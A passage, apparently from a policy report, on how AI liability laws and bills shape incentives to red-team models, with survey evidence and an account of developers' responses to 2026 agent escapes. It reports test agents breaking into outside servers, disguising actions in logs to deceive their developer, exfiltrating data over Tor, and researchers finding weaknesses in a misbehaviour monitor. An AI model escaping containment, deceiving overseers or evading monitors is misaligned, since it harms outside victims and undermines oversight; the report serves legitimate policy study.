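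### What happened with environmental audits

Environmental law offers a more direct test, because governments changed the legal consequences of looking for problems and researchers could study how companies responded. In an *environmental self-audit*, a company checks whether it complies with pollution rules. Companies complained in the 1980s and 1990s that regulators and plaintiffs could use the results against them.

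State legislatures responded with audit-privilege laws, beginning with Oregon's in 1993. These laws generally let a company withhold its audit report in lawsuits and enforcement cases, usually only if it promptly corrected any violations. Other states offered immunity from penalties to companies that reported violations themselves, and some offered both. By the end of the decade, roughly half the states had at least one of these protections. None of them could stop a federal court from ordering disclosure in a case under federal environmental law.

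The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privilege laws and reduced penalties instead. Under a policy that took effect in January 1996, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it quickly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the civil penalty. The EPA can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rules. If the company found the violation in some other way but meets the remaining conditions, the punitive part is reduced by 75%.

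The evidence that secrecy increased auditing is weak. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that audited said they did so partly to find and correct violations before government inspectors did. That supports the Ninth Circuit's prediction in *Dowling*, although companies that already audited were the ones least likely to have been scared off auditing. In 1998, the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturing facilities and found no sign that those in states with audit laws audited more than those elsewhere. The comparison was fairly crude because the laws were new and the states that passed them may have differed in other ways. It also cannot show what would have happened if the privilege had applied in federal cases.

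Reduced penalties produced more visible results. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the EPA's policy to disclose actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared these cases with violations the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and were more likely to involve missing reports and less likely to involve pollution. Companies may have used the policy to clear up paperwork without disclosing serious problems, or may have had few serious problems to disclose.

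In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used data on individual facilities to study which ones disclosed violations. A facility was more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently taken enforcement action there, or if it had immunity from prosecution for what it disclosed. In the terms of the model, recent enforcement raises a company's estimate of *q*, while immunity lowers the cost of finding a fault. However, the study didn't measure how hard companies looked for violations, and those that disclosed more may only have been reporting violations they already knew about.

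## What AI-specific laws and bills do to the incentive to test

The EPA got companies to disclose violations by lowering the cost of disclosure. Legislators are now changing the incentives to test AI more directly. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that push the largest developers to test their models and report what goes wrong. In Congress, three proposals would make developers pay when an AI system harms somebody. Two others would let the government shut down a model or would ban some models outright, which could also stop safety tests on those models. None of the federal proposals has become law.

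### Duties to test and report

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Testing duty since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Main coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed above 10^25 operations |
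| State of mind | None for most duties, but reasonable good-faith statements are safe | None for a missed report | Intent or negligence |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Room for research | Some deception during tests need not be reported | The text passed in June 2025 left out universities doing academic research | Research-only models and most testing before release |

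SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but does not prescribe any particular test. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risk from models that only its staff use. The law addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. When the company releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them.

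Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own safety framework. A developer that promises weekly red-teaming but does it monthly violates the law, even though it tests as often as a compliant developer that promised monthly red-teaming. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less testing, although their promises are public.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and those records would have been as useful to a fraud victim's lawyer as to a scientist. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The main remaining difference is that New York gives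 developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days.

#### Which failed tests a developer must report

Most of the incidents that SB 53 makes reportable involve death, injury or catastrophe, so the harm to Hugging Face would not have been enough to require a report. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The drafters plainly had red-teaming in mind here, because they excluded deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exclusion, every test that got a model to deceive its developer could require a report to the state, and developers would have a reason to run fewer of these tests.

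However, the exclusion is narrow. OpenAI designed its ExploitGym runs to bring out hacking, and as a side effect some agents deceived OpenAI by disguising some of their actions in the log. That deception probably falls outside the exclusion, so OpenAI would have had to report it if it also showed a sufficiently increased risk. If responders had found the deception on 5 July, together with the takeover of the package service, California's deadline would have been 20 July, one day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. If New York's law had been in force, its deadline would have been 8 July, the day the agents built their second message board.

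SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so journalists can't use that law to obtain them. The exemption does not create a privilege against a plaintiff's request for the same facts in a lawsuit.

Federal officials have asked for more than either state, with less legal basis. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force warned companies on 9 October that they "must immediately disclose incidents". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the warning threatened unspecified consequences. A company cannot tell from such a warning whether a small escape counts, or whether prompt disclosure will earn it any leniency. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the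 Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators in September that the law does not require AI companies to report attacks on their frontier models. That is nearly right, though SB 53 does cover theft of a model or tampering with it if this leads to death or bodily injury.

#### The European duty and its research exclusions

Of the three laws, only the EU AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act's fines are also much larger. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million under the Act, but at most $1 million for one violation in California.

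One of Article 2's two research exclusions covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It would rarely help a student who probes a commercial chatbot, which is not a research-only model, but the student hardly needs it because the testing duty falls on the provider.

The other exclusion covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system *for its intended purpose* outside a laboratory or simulation. It is unclear whether AISI's July test fits this definition. The test used the open internet, which is outside a simulation, but breaking into computers is not the intended purpose of a general-purpose model. A provider that ran a similar test in Europe could argue that the test was excluded as pre-market research,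 and a regulator could reasonably disagree.

An exclusion from the AI Act removes only the Act's own duties. The pre-market exclusion requires testing to follow other applicable EU law, and national hacking statutes still apply. If an agent under test enters a German company's server, the research exclusion gives the tester no defence to a hacking charge or a claim for damages.

The Act's duties also probably don't cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack in OpenAI's test. They apply to models on the European market, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Act's recitals exclude models that a company uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product. SB 53 is better here because a large developer's framework must address internal use.

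#### Shallow tests

A law can require a company to test, but it cannot easily control how thoroughly the company does so. The developer in the earlier model of when testing pays faces a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause $200 million in harm, and victims win one case in ten. With no duty to test, it skips a $2 million test that would certainly find the flaw. If the law required some test, the developer could buy one for $200,000 that finds the flaw only a fifth of the time. Including repairs and lawsuits, its expected cost is $2.1 million with the cheap test and $3.5 million with the thorough one, so it buys the cheap one. This reduces the expected cost to society from $20 million to $16.5 million, while the thorough test would have reduced it to $3.5 million.

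If a court accepts a shallow test as evidence of reasonable care, a company has another reason to prefer one. The company gets some protection in a lawsuit without learning anything that would oblige it to delay a release.

The EU has tried to deal with this by requiring state-of-the-art testing in its AI Act. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets a further standard, under which signatories should bring out a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could. This standard is right for finding dangerous abilities, but meeting it usually means switching off safeguards and building realistic targets, which also makes an escape more harmful. The Act requires this riskier kind of test without protecting the tester from lawsuits.

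Some federal proposals would give developers less choice over testing. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require large developers to submit to outside audits and report safety incidents to federal and state regulators (Lori Trahan's office, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). It would also bar states from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Another bill, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a risk evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to give it information before deploying an advanced system (Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Blumenthal was still asking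 colleagues to support the bill a year later.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, asked at the same Senate hearing for compulsory "embedded evaluations". In LaCasse's description, independent researchers with employee-level access carry these out throughout a model's development. Apollo would benefit commercially from such a rule, but the argument is sound, because a developer can prepare a model for one examination before release much more easily than hide problems from somebody who works there for months.

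### Liability for a test that goes wrong

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law will make AI safer than new rules would. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, warns that nobody might be liable for an AI agent's conduct, even when the same conduct by a person would be a crime. The sponsors of the liability bills want to close that gap but propose quite different standards.

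| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest step | Announced on 1 October 2026 | Discussion draft released on 7 October 2026 | Introduced on 29 September 2025 and sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Who could be liable | Operators and developers of AI agents | Developers | Developers and, in some cases, those who use or operate the system |
| State of mind | Recklessness for operators; for developers, they knew or should have known of the hacking ability | None: reasonable care is no defence | Lack of reasonable care, or none for a product that was defective when sold |
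| Consequence | Criminal penalties and civil liability | Damages | Damages and injunctions, with civil penalties in suits by the US attorney general |
| Exception for safety tests | None announced | None announced | None in its liability provisions |

#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, propose amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators liable if they recklessly let an AI agent cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they left out reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. 葉 reports that the US attorney general and state attorneys general could both bring cases.

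Hawley compares agents to other products. He told the hearing that if an agent crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Murphy wants executives to face prison. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were less keen because they feared regulation would let China catch up.

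The engineer whose agent entered Marlow Freight's server believed the agent's network was sealed. Under the current CFAA, that belief is a strong defence because nobody intended the access. Under the new bill, the liability of the engineer's company as a developer would depend on two other questions.

The first is whether the company knew or should have known that the agent could hack. A company that sets an agent a hacking exercise can hardly deny this, and a past evaluation would show directly that it knew. GPT-5.5's results on ExploitGym, for example, are weak evidence of intent under present law but excellent evidence of hacking ability, which is all the bill requires on this point.

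Under a "should have known" standard, a company cannot protect itself through ignorance, so developers would not necessarily avoid such evaluations. After the incidents of 2026, a leading developer would struggle to claim that it had no idea its agents could hack. A test therefore adds little to its exposure. But a small company with a modest coding model could plausibly argue that nobody would have expected the model to break into anything. An evaluation that showed otherwise would take that argument away, so a company that wanted to keep the argument would have a reason not to run the test.

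The harder question is which safeguards count. 葉 describes protective measures to prevent hacking, which could include a sealed network and someone watching the logs. Stanciuc describes "reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills", which sounds more like training and filters. The difference matters for red-teaming because testers often remove the filters on purpose. If courts looked only at the model, almost any serious hacking test would begin by omitting a safeguard. If they also counted containment, testers could make up for the missing filters with measures such as a sealed network.

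On the more sensible reading, which counts both, the AI company in the Marlow case would probably escape liability if it had checked the network and the agent had used a flaw nobody knew about, but would probably be liable if nobody had checked whether the machine was connected to the internet. That was roughly the failure in the incidents involving Anthropic and Irregular, and under this bill it could lead to a criminal case even though nobody meant to attack anyone.

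Federal law rarely makes carelessness a crime, but under the Clean Water Act, a person who negligently pollutes a river can go to prison for up to a year. Such a penalty could affect testing more than the number of prosecutions would suggest, because insurance can cover a company's damages but not an engineer's prison sentence. Staff might refuse to run the most dangerous tests, or insist on a written containment check first, which would be a good result.

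It is unclear how careless a developer would have to be to be liable. Roll Call describes liability for "reckless design", which would not normally cover an engineer who never thought about the internet connection, though a "should have known" standard could. Congress would need to settle this before testers could tell whether an honest oversight was a crime.

A contracted evaluator would be in a better position than the developer. If it runs the agent, it is presumably the operator, and the bill makes operators liable only if they are reckless. A developer that tests its own agent would be both developer and operator. The CFAA already exempts authorised work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. That exemption could protect the National Security Agency if the amendment left it unchanged, but it could not protect a private evaluator or AISI.

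Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" the bill, and LaCasse refers to plans to introduce it. But *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as already introduced.

#### The CLAIM Act

A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her draft, whose name stands for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

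Under a strict liability statute, a victim would no longer need to prove that an agent under test is "abnormally dangerous". The effect on testing would depend on when the harm happened. A developer that must pay for everything its released agents do has a strong reason to find their faults before release. If it must also pay for every escape during a test, each test becomes more expensive, however good the containment. The incentive to find faults should usually outweigh that added expense when a fault would be expensive after release. But a test that mainly produces public knowledge, such as research on a model the company will never sell, would become more expensive without saving the company anything later.

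Congress could apply strict liability to released agents and negligence to contained tests. Developers would then have an incentive to call risky internal use a test, so the statute would need to define "test" carefully. The draft's focus on developers also leaves a contracted evaluator's liability unclear, particularly where the developer supplied the model and the evaluator built the faulty network.

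#### The AI LEAD Act

The oldest of the liability bills treats AI systems as products. Josh Hawley introduced it with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, mainly in response to chatbots that had harmed teenagers. If parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car, Hawley asked in his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), "Why should AI be treated any differently?" *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that this bill and the Energy Department bill would set back American AI and the economy.

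The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* defines "design" to include "training, testing, auditing, and fine-tuning" a system, as well as unexpected skills that appear in it. A developer that tests carelessly has therefore arguably failed to take reasonable care over the design. The bill also allows claims for financial injury, which courts often reject under negligence law.

Ruth Hale, who lost $80,000 to a message written by a chatbot, would benefit from this. To win a failure-to-warn claim against the developer, she would have to prove that it knew of the risk when the product left its control, or reasonably should have foreseen it given the science at the time. The red team's report would prove actual knowledge. But not testing wouldn't be enough to protect the developer, because Hale could use other people's research to show that the risk was foreseeable. This weakens the incentive to avoid testing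 but doesn't remove it, because the report would still make her case easier.

The bill also limits what a developer gains from a shallow test. A court may consider whether the developer complied with safety regulations, but it can still find a compliant product defective. If the developer broke an applicable product safety rule, the court would have to treat the product as defective with respect to the risk that the rule addressed.

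The bill would help Marlow much less. Strict liability applies to products that were defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and a model that escapes during an internal test may never have been sold or distributed to anyone. Marlow's lawyer could argue that handing the model to an outside evaluator was distribution, or that careless testing is a separate ground for suing. Even then, Marlow might not be able to sue. The heading of the bill's main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the bill only mentions suits by attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Customers whose records the agent copied could probably sue, but Marlow, the haulage firm that paid the investigators, might have to rely on an attorney general to do so.

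The bill could also create liability for people who test models that somebody else built. It calls anyone who uses or operates an AI system a "deployer". A deployer becomes liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system in a way that the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably expected, and that changes something like the model's function or intended use. An outside researcher who downloads a model and strips out its safeguards may well have made such a modification. The bill excuses modifications that solely reduce risk, but stripping out safeguards increases risk at first, even if the research later helps to reduce it.

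A contracted evaluator has better protection, because a use that the developer intended does not count as misuse or modification. The contract should therefore describe the planned test, including the removal of safeguards. If the evaluator is sued, the court must dismiss it from the case on request, as long as the developer is also a defendant and can pay, and the evaluator is not liable for its own conduct.

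That protection disappears if no American court can reach the developer. The deployer can then be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. A small American laboratory that tests a downloadable model from China could therefore be liable in the Chinese company's place. The bill would make it particularly risky to test these models, which need outside testing as much as any others.

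### Powers to stop a model and bans on building one

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill generally covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). These companies would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a model might cause catastrophic harm.

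Civil penalties would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. If an emergency order had required OpenAI to shut down its research model's family by 23 July, the version it missed until 29 July could have cost it $120 million, unless the department excused an honest mistake. A company facing such penalties would want an accurate list of every copy of a model before starting a test.

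The bill would also make companies report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including the model and data about what it did. This could improve testing a good deal, because a company could no longer limit its exposure by keeping poor logs, and investigators could rerun the model to find out why it had escaped. People suing the company could also obtain these records. A stored copy of a dangerous model could be stolen, so the duty makes sense only with strong security.

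The shutdown power could also discourage rigorous testing. A developer that finds and reports an alarming ability could lose the use of its model, while a rival that ran an easier test keeps using its own. The bill's graduated responses reduce this problem, because the department could start by limiting access. It could also make clear that a company may continue contained safety tests on a model it must withdraw from all other uses.

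The bill might also reduce outside testing. A developer cannot shut down copies of a model once others have downloaded it. If the duty applied to published models, large companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing them, and researchers would lose the models they can study without an account.

Moran said the bill was about keeping human control over technology. Supporters include the AI Policy Network, whose president, Mark Beall, argued, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." The Trump administration has argued more generally that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive. On 6 August, Ted Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

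#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause and a ban.

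Whether a safety test could break such a law depends on what the tester does. *Eliciting* a trait means bringing out something the model can already do, for example with a better prompt. If the law forbids developing a system with that trait, any offence took place during training, and the test only reveals it. The tester may have done nothing wrong, but the developer now has written proof that its model is illegal. If Reason is right about existing models, many developers would be in this position. Few legal rules would give them a stronger reason not to test, unless the law also required testing.

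*Building* a trait is riskier for the tester. Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to lie or pursue a hidden goal so they can check whether their detection methods work. If that trait were on the list, the experiment would create what the law prohibited. Evaluators also retrain models to learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and it is often unclear whether the retraining uncovered an ability or added it.

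The federal law on biological weapons addresses a similar problem. It makes it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that a protective, research or other peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. A laboratory can therefore keep a small sample for vaccine research, though a prosecutor can still question the amount. A similar AI law could permit a small deceptive model on an isolated machine and forbid a large one with internet access.

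In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Even this ban would need an exception for testing, because the obvious way to find out whether a model can improve AI systems is to have it try. The exception would have to limit how capable the resulting system could be and require the tester to contain or delete it afterwards.

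## Evidence on whether legal risk changes what gets tested

Most research on how testers respond to legal risk concerns software security, where people look for flaws in products, often without the maker's permission. An outside researcher probing a chatbot is in a similar position. The evidence on organisations that test AI agents is newer and comes mainly from what they did after the escapes of July 2026.

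A *chilling effect* occurs when people give up lawful or useful activity because they fear legal consequences. It is hard to measure because a test that nobody ran leaves no record. Researchers have instead counted how often companies refuse permission, how many testers fear legal consequences, and how many say they dropped or changed a project. Only dropped or changed projects are direct evidence of a chilling effect, though the tester may have had other reasons.

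### Asking 75 companies for permission

In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues had four established security researchers, two academic and two independent, write to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software. Each letter asked for permission to test one named product.

The team excluded 16 companies that might never have received the request and six exchanges that it ended itself. Among the remaining 53 companies, 13 of the 33 contacted by an academic agreed, compared with 2 of the 20 contacted by an independent researcher. Of the companies that did not agree, only five refused outright, and the rest never answered or stopped replying. Of the 15 that agreed, two set no conditions, four wanted editorial control over the published report, and one took eight months to approve the request.

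The gap between academics and independents is large, but the researchers' status may not explain all of it. Of the 33 companies the academics contacted, 15 had a public policy for receiving reports of flaws, compared with three of the 20 the independents contacted, and companies with such a policy seemed somewhat more willing to agree. The team also refused phone calls so that the exchanges would be comparable. Nine companies asked for a call, and most of those stopped replying, so the study probably understates how many would have agreed.

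Three other researchers agreed to send letters but then withdrew. Two of them feared retribution from companies they worked with or that funded their projects. Their fear was commercial rather than legal, so a promise not to sue would not have removed it.

### What researchers say they gave up

Researchers who are refused permission may test a product anyway, so several groups have asked researchers about their own decisions. Gamero-Garrido's team surveyed people who posted on security mailing lists. A volunteer group convened by the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, published *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* in 2016. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for a legal defence for security researchers under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, ran a survey with the trade body techUK in 2020, covered in ITPro's *80% of cyber professionals say the Computer Misuse Act is working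 against them*. It ran another for its *Bringing the UK’s cyber laws into the 21st century* (2023). Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed security researchers and journalists about threats they had received.

| Survey | Who answered | Fear | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2016 | 414 people who find software flaws | 60% worried about legal action when deciding whether to report a flaw | 4% typically did not report flaws, for any reason |
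| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | 110 security researchers | About half had feared legal action | 38% agreed that legal concerns had made them skip a target |
| CyberUp and techUK, 2020 | 46 people from 11 organisations | 80% had worried about breaking the law | About 40% said the Act had been a barrier to them or colleagues |
| CyberUp Campaign, 2023 | 79 security professionals, far fewer on some questions | 10 of 14 threat researchers worried at least occasionally about breaching the Act | Respondents dropped about a third of threat investigations |
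| Doe and Whittaker, 2026 | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | 44% said fear of threats had affected their work | 63% of those who received a legal threat did not change or retract anything |

The 60% in the NTIA survey comes from a question about reporting a flaw that the respondent had already found, so it does not show whether fear stopped anyone from testing. Respondents could also select as many worries as they liked without having acted on any of them, but 92% said they generally coordinated with the company or a third party when they disclosed a flaw. The group that ran the survey recruited through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected its sample to lean towards people who had dealt with disclosure before.

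Gamero-Garrido's survey is the most useful because it compared legal concerns with practical reasons for skipping a target: the product was unpopular, the work would take too long, or respondents lacked data or computing power. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly that they had skipped a target because of legal concerns as they were, on average, for the other reasons. In written comments, more than 15 people described abandoning a target, and one had "sat on a vuln for a decade". Others did the work but published it anonymously out of fear.

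A quarter of the respondents who said they had never feared legal action still agreed that legal concerns had made them skip a target. Some may have weighed the law without thinking of this as fear, and others may have misread a question.

Selection bias is a bigger problem. The team invited 1,369 people and got 110 usable responses, about 42 of which reported skipping a target. If none of the other invitees had ever skipped one, the true share would be about 3%, not 38%. That assumption is extreme, but people with a legal story to tell were probably more likely to respond. Selection also biased the result in the other direction, because people driven out of security research by legal threats were less likely to be posting on the mailing lists.

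In the 2017 survey, 22% of respondents had received a legal threat, but only two people had been sued. Doe and Whittaker found that 52% of the researchers they surveyed had received a legal threat, but they recruited through their own websites and social media, so the two figures do not show that threats are rising. Their respondents said researchers sometimes backed down because an employer chose to avoid a lawsuit, and sometimes because they had no lawyer to explain how serious the threat was. The 44% whose work had been affected by fear included people worried about criminals, who had threatened nearly a third of the researchers.

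#### The British campaign's figures

The CyberUp surveys are the weakest of these. The CyberUp Campaign reports that 71% of threat intelligence researchers (people who track attackers and their methods) feared breaching the Act by accident, but that was ten out of 14 people. In January 2026, the campaign repeated the percentage to Parliament without the sample size in its *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026).

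Its estimates for the whole industry are even less reliable. Three of 17 respondents said their organisations had lost 50 or more employees to competitors in countries with looser laws. From this, the campaign calculated that 337 British security firms might have lost 16,850 workers. But the responding organisations had about 28,000 employees on average, and many small firms have fewer than 50.

The campaign also claimed that British vulnerability research would have brought at least three times the benefit under a better law, because researchers had halted over a third of it. But if they completed the other two-thirds, and the halted projects were as valuable as the rest, finishing everything would have brought about 1.5 times the benefit.

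In its invitation to *CyberUp's 2024 Survey on the Computer Misuse Act 1990* (2024), the campaign told respondents that the results would help it build a case to the new government for updating the Act. These surveys are good evidence that some British professionals find the law confusing and have dropped work because of it, but they cannot show how many.

### What AI testers reported in 2024

Longpre and colleagues described several ways AI testers held back in 2024. Some chose milder attacks, or tested text when images would have revealed more. Many waited for someone else to test a model first, then copied the methods that had not got that person into trouble. Testers also shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, which made the results harder to reproduce.

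These observations came from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. The paper does not report how many people held back or how often, and it argues for a safe harbour that would have helped its authors. Still, they were experienced testers describing their own field, and the account suspensions they documented did happen.

They worried most about losing their accounts, as did the researchers in the Hacking Policy Council's 2024 letter. A company's promise not to sue might therefore change little for this group if the company could still ban them.

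### What changed after July 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all stopped some work after their agents escaped, and all three had reasons other than the law.

#### OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each project before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release.

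Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) described a two-week pause in model *testing*, but OpenAI said in its own statement that it had paused *training*. The difference matters because OpenAI kept testing during the pause, when it red-teamed its research systems. It then kept its largest planned training run on hold while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations. Many projects had to wait for more secure systems, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work. A company that wanted to avoid learning about its models' faults would have cut back on testing and safety work instead.

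OpenAI also now requires automated monitors to check the reasoning and actions of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in an evaluation. OpenAI estimates that the monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the models they check. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI calculates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

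Keeping the product safeguards on would also have helped. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that surround the public ChatGPT and found that they could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But those safeguards can hide what the model can do without them, whereas monitoring leaves its abilities intact.

OpenAI said it made these changes for security and alignment. It also had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that it was not simply reacting to the break-in. It did not mention legal risk, but this is only weak evidence that legal risk played no part, because a company expecting lawsuits has good reason not to discuss its lawyers' advice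 in public.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic paused outside evaluators' hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. At the start of September, a few of the affected training environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring tools.

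The pause on outside tests is the clearest case of contracted evaluators losing work. Fear of liability could explain it, because Anthropic may have to pay for an escape from a network someone else runs. Security concerns explain it equally well, because Anthropic cannot easily check that network, which makes an escape more likely.

#### AISI

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped all related evaluations. It also cut off every user's access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

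AISI kept testing dangerous behaviour in simulations while it rebuilt its systems. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulating the targets was a safer way to study this danger because it put no outsiders at risk, although a simulation cannot reproduce everything an agent might find on the real internet.

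#### What they published

AISI released some of the prompts from its July test, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not release theirs, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI sells no product and is less likely to face a lawsuit, so legal risk may explain part of the difference. But the companies also have trade secrets to protect, and publishing a test's prompts can spoil it for later use.

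LASST's September lawsuit drew heavily on a report that, as Platformer points out, OpenAI did not have to publish in such detail. In October, OpenAI still disclosed damaging findings about suppressed monitoring alerts, which California later cited. This suggests that lawsuits do not quickly stop companies from publishing such findings.

This evidence covers one company over a few weeks, and outsiders cannot see what it decided not to publish. If California's complaint about OpenAI's subpoena answers is fair, the company may be willing to publish findings it can explain in its own words but resist demands for the underlying records.

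### Contact with outside evaluators

Evaluators have asked for more access since July. For example, METR called for independent investigations, and Apollo Research called for compulsory embedded evaluations. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn also told senators that companies should preserve records of their agents' reasoning, Roll Call reported. Such records would be very useful to anyone suing over an escape, so an evaluator worried mainly about lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for them. However, the main lawsuits so far have named developers, so Apollo and METR have less to fear from the records.

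Developers have continued to give METR access. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misbehaving agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR also published a review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report.

A developer's own staff may face a different risk when they talk to an evaluator, which is dismissal. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he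 was told the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

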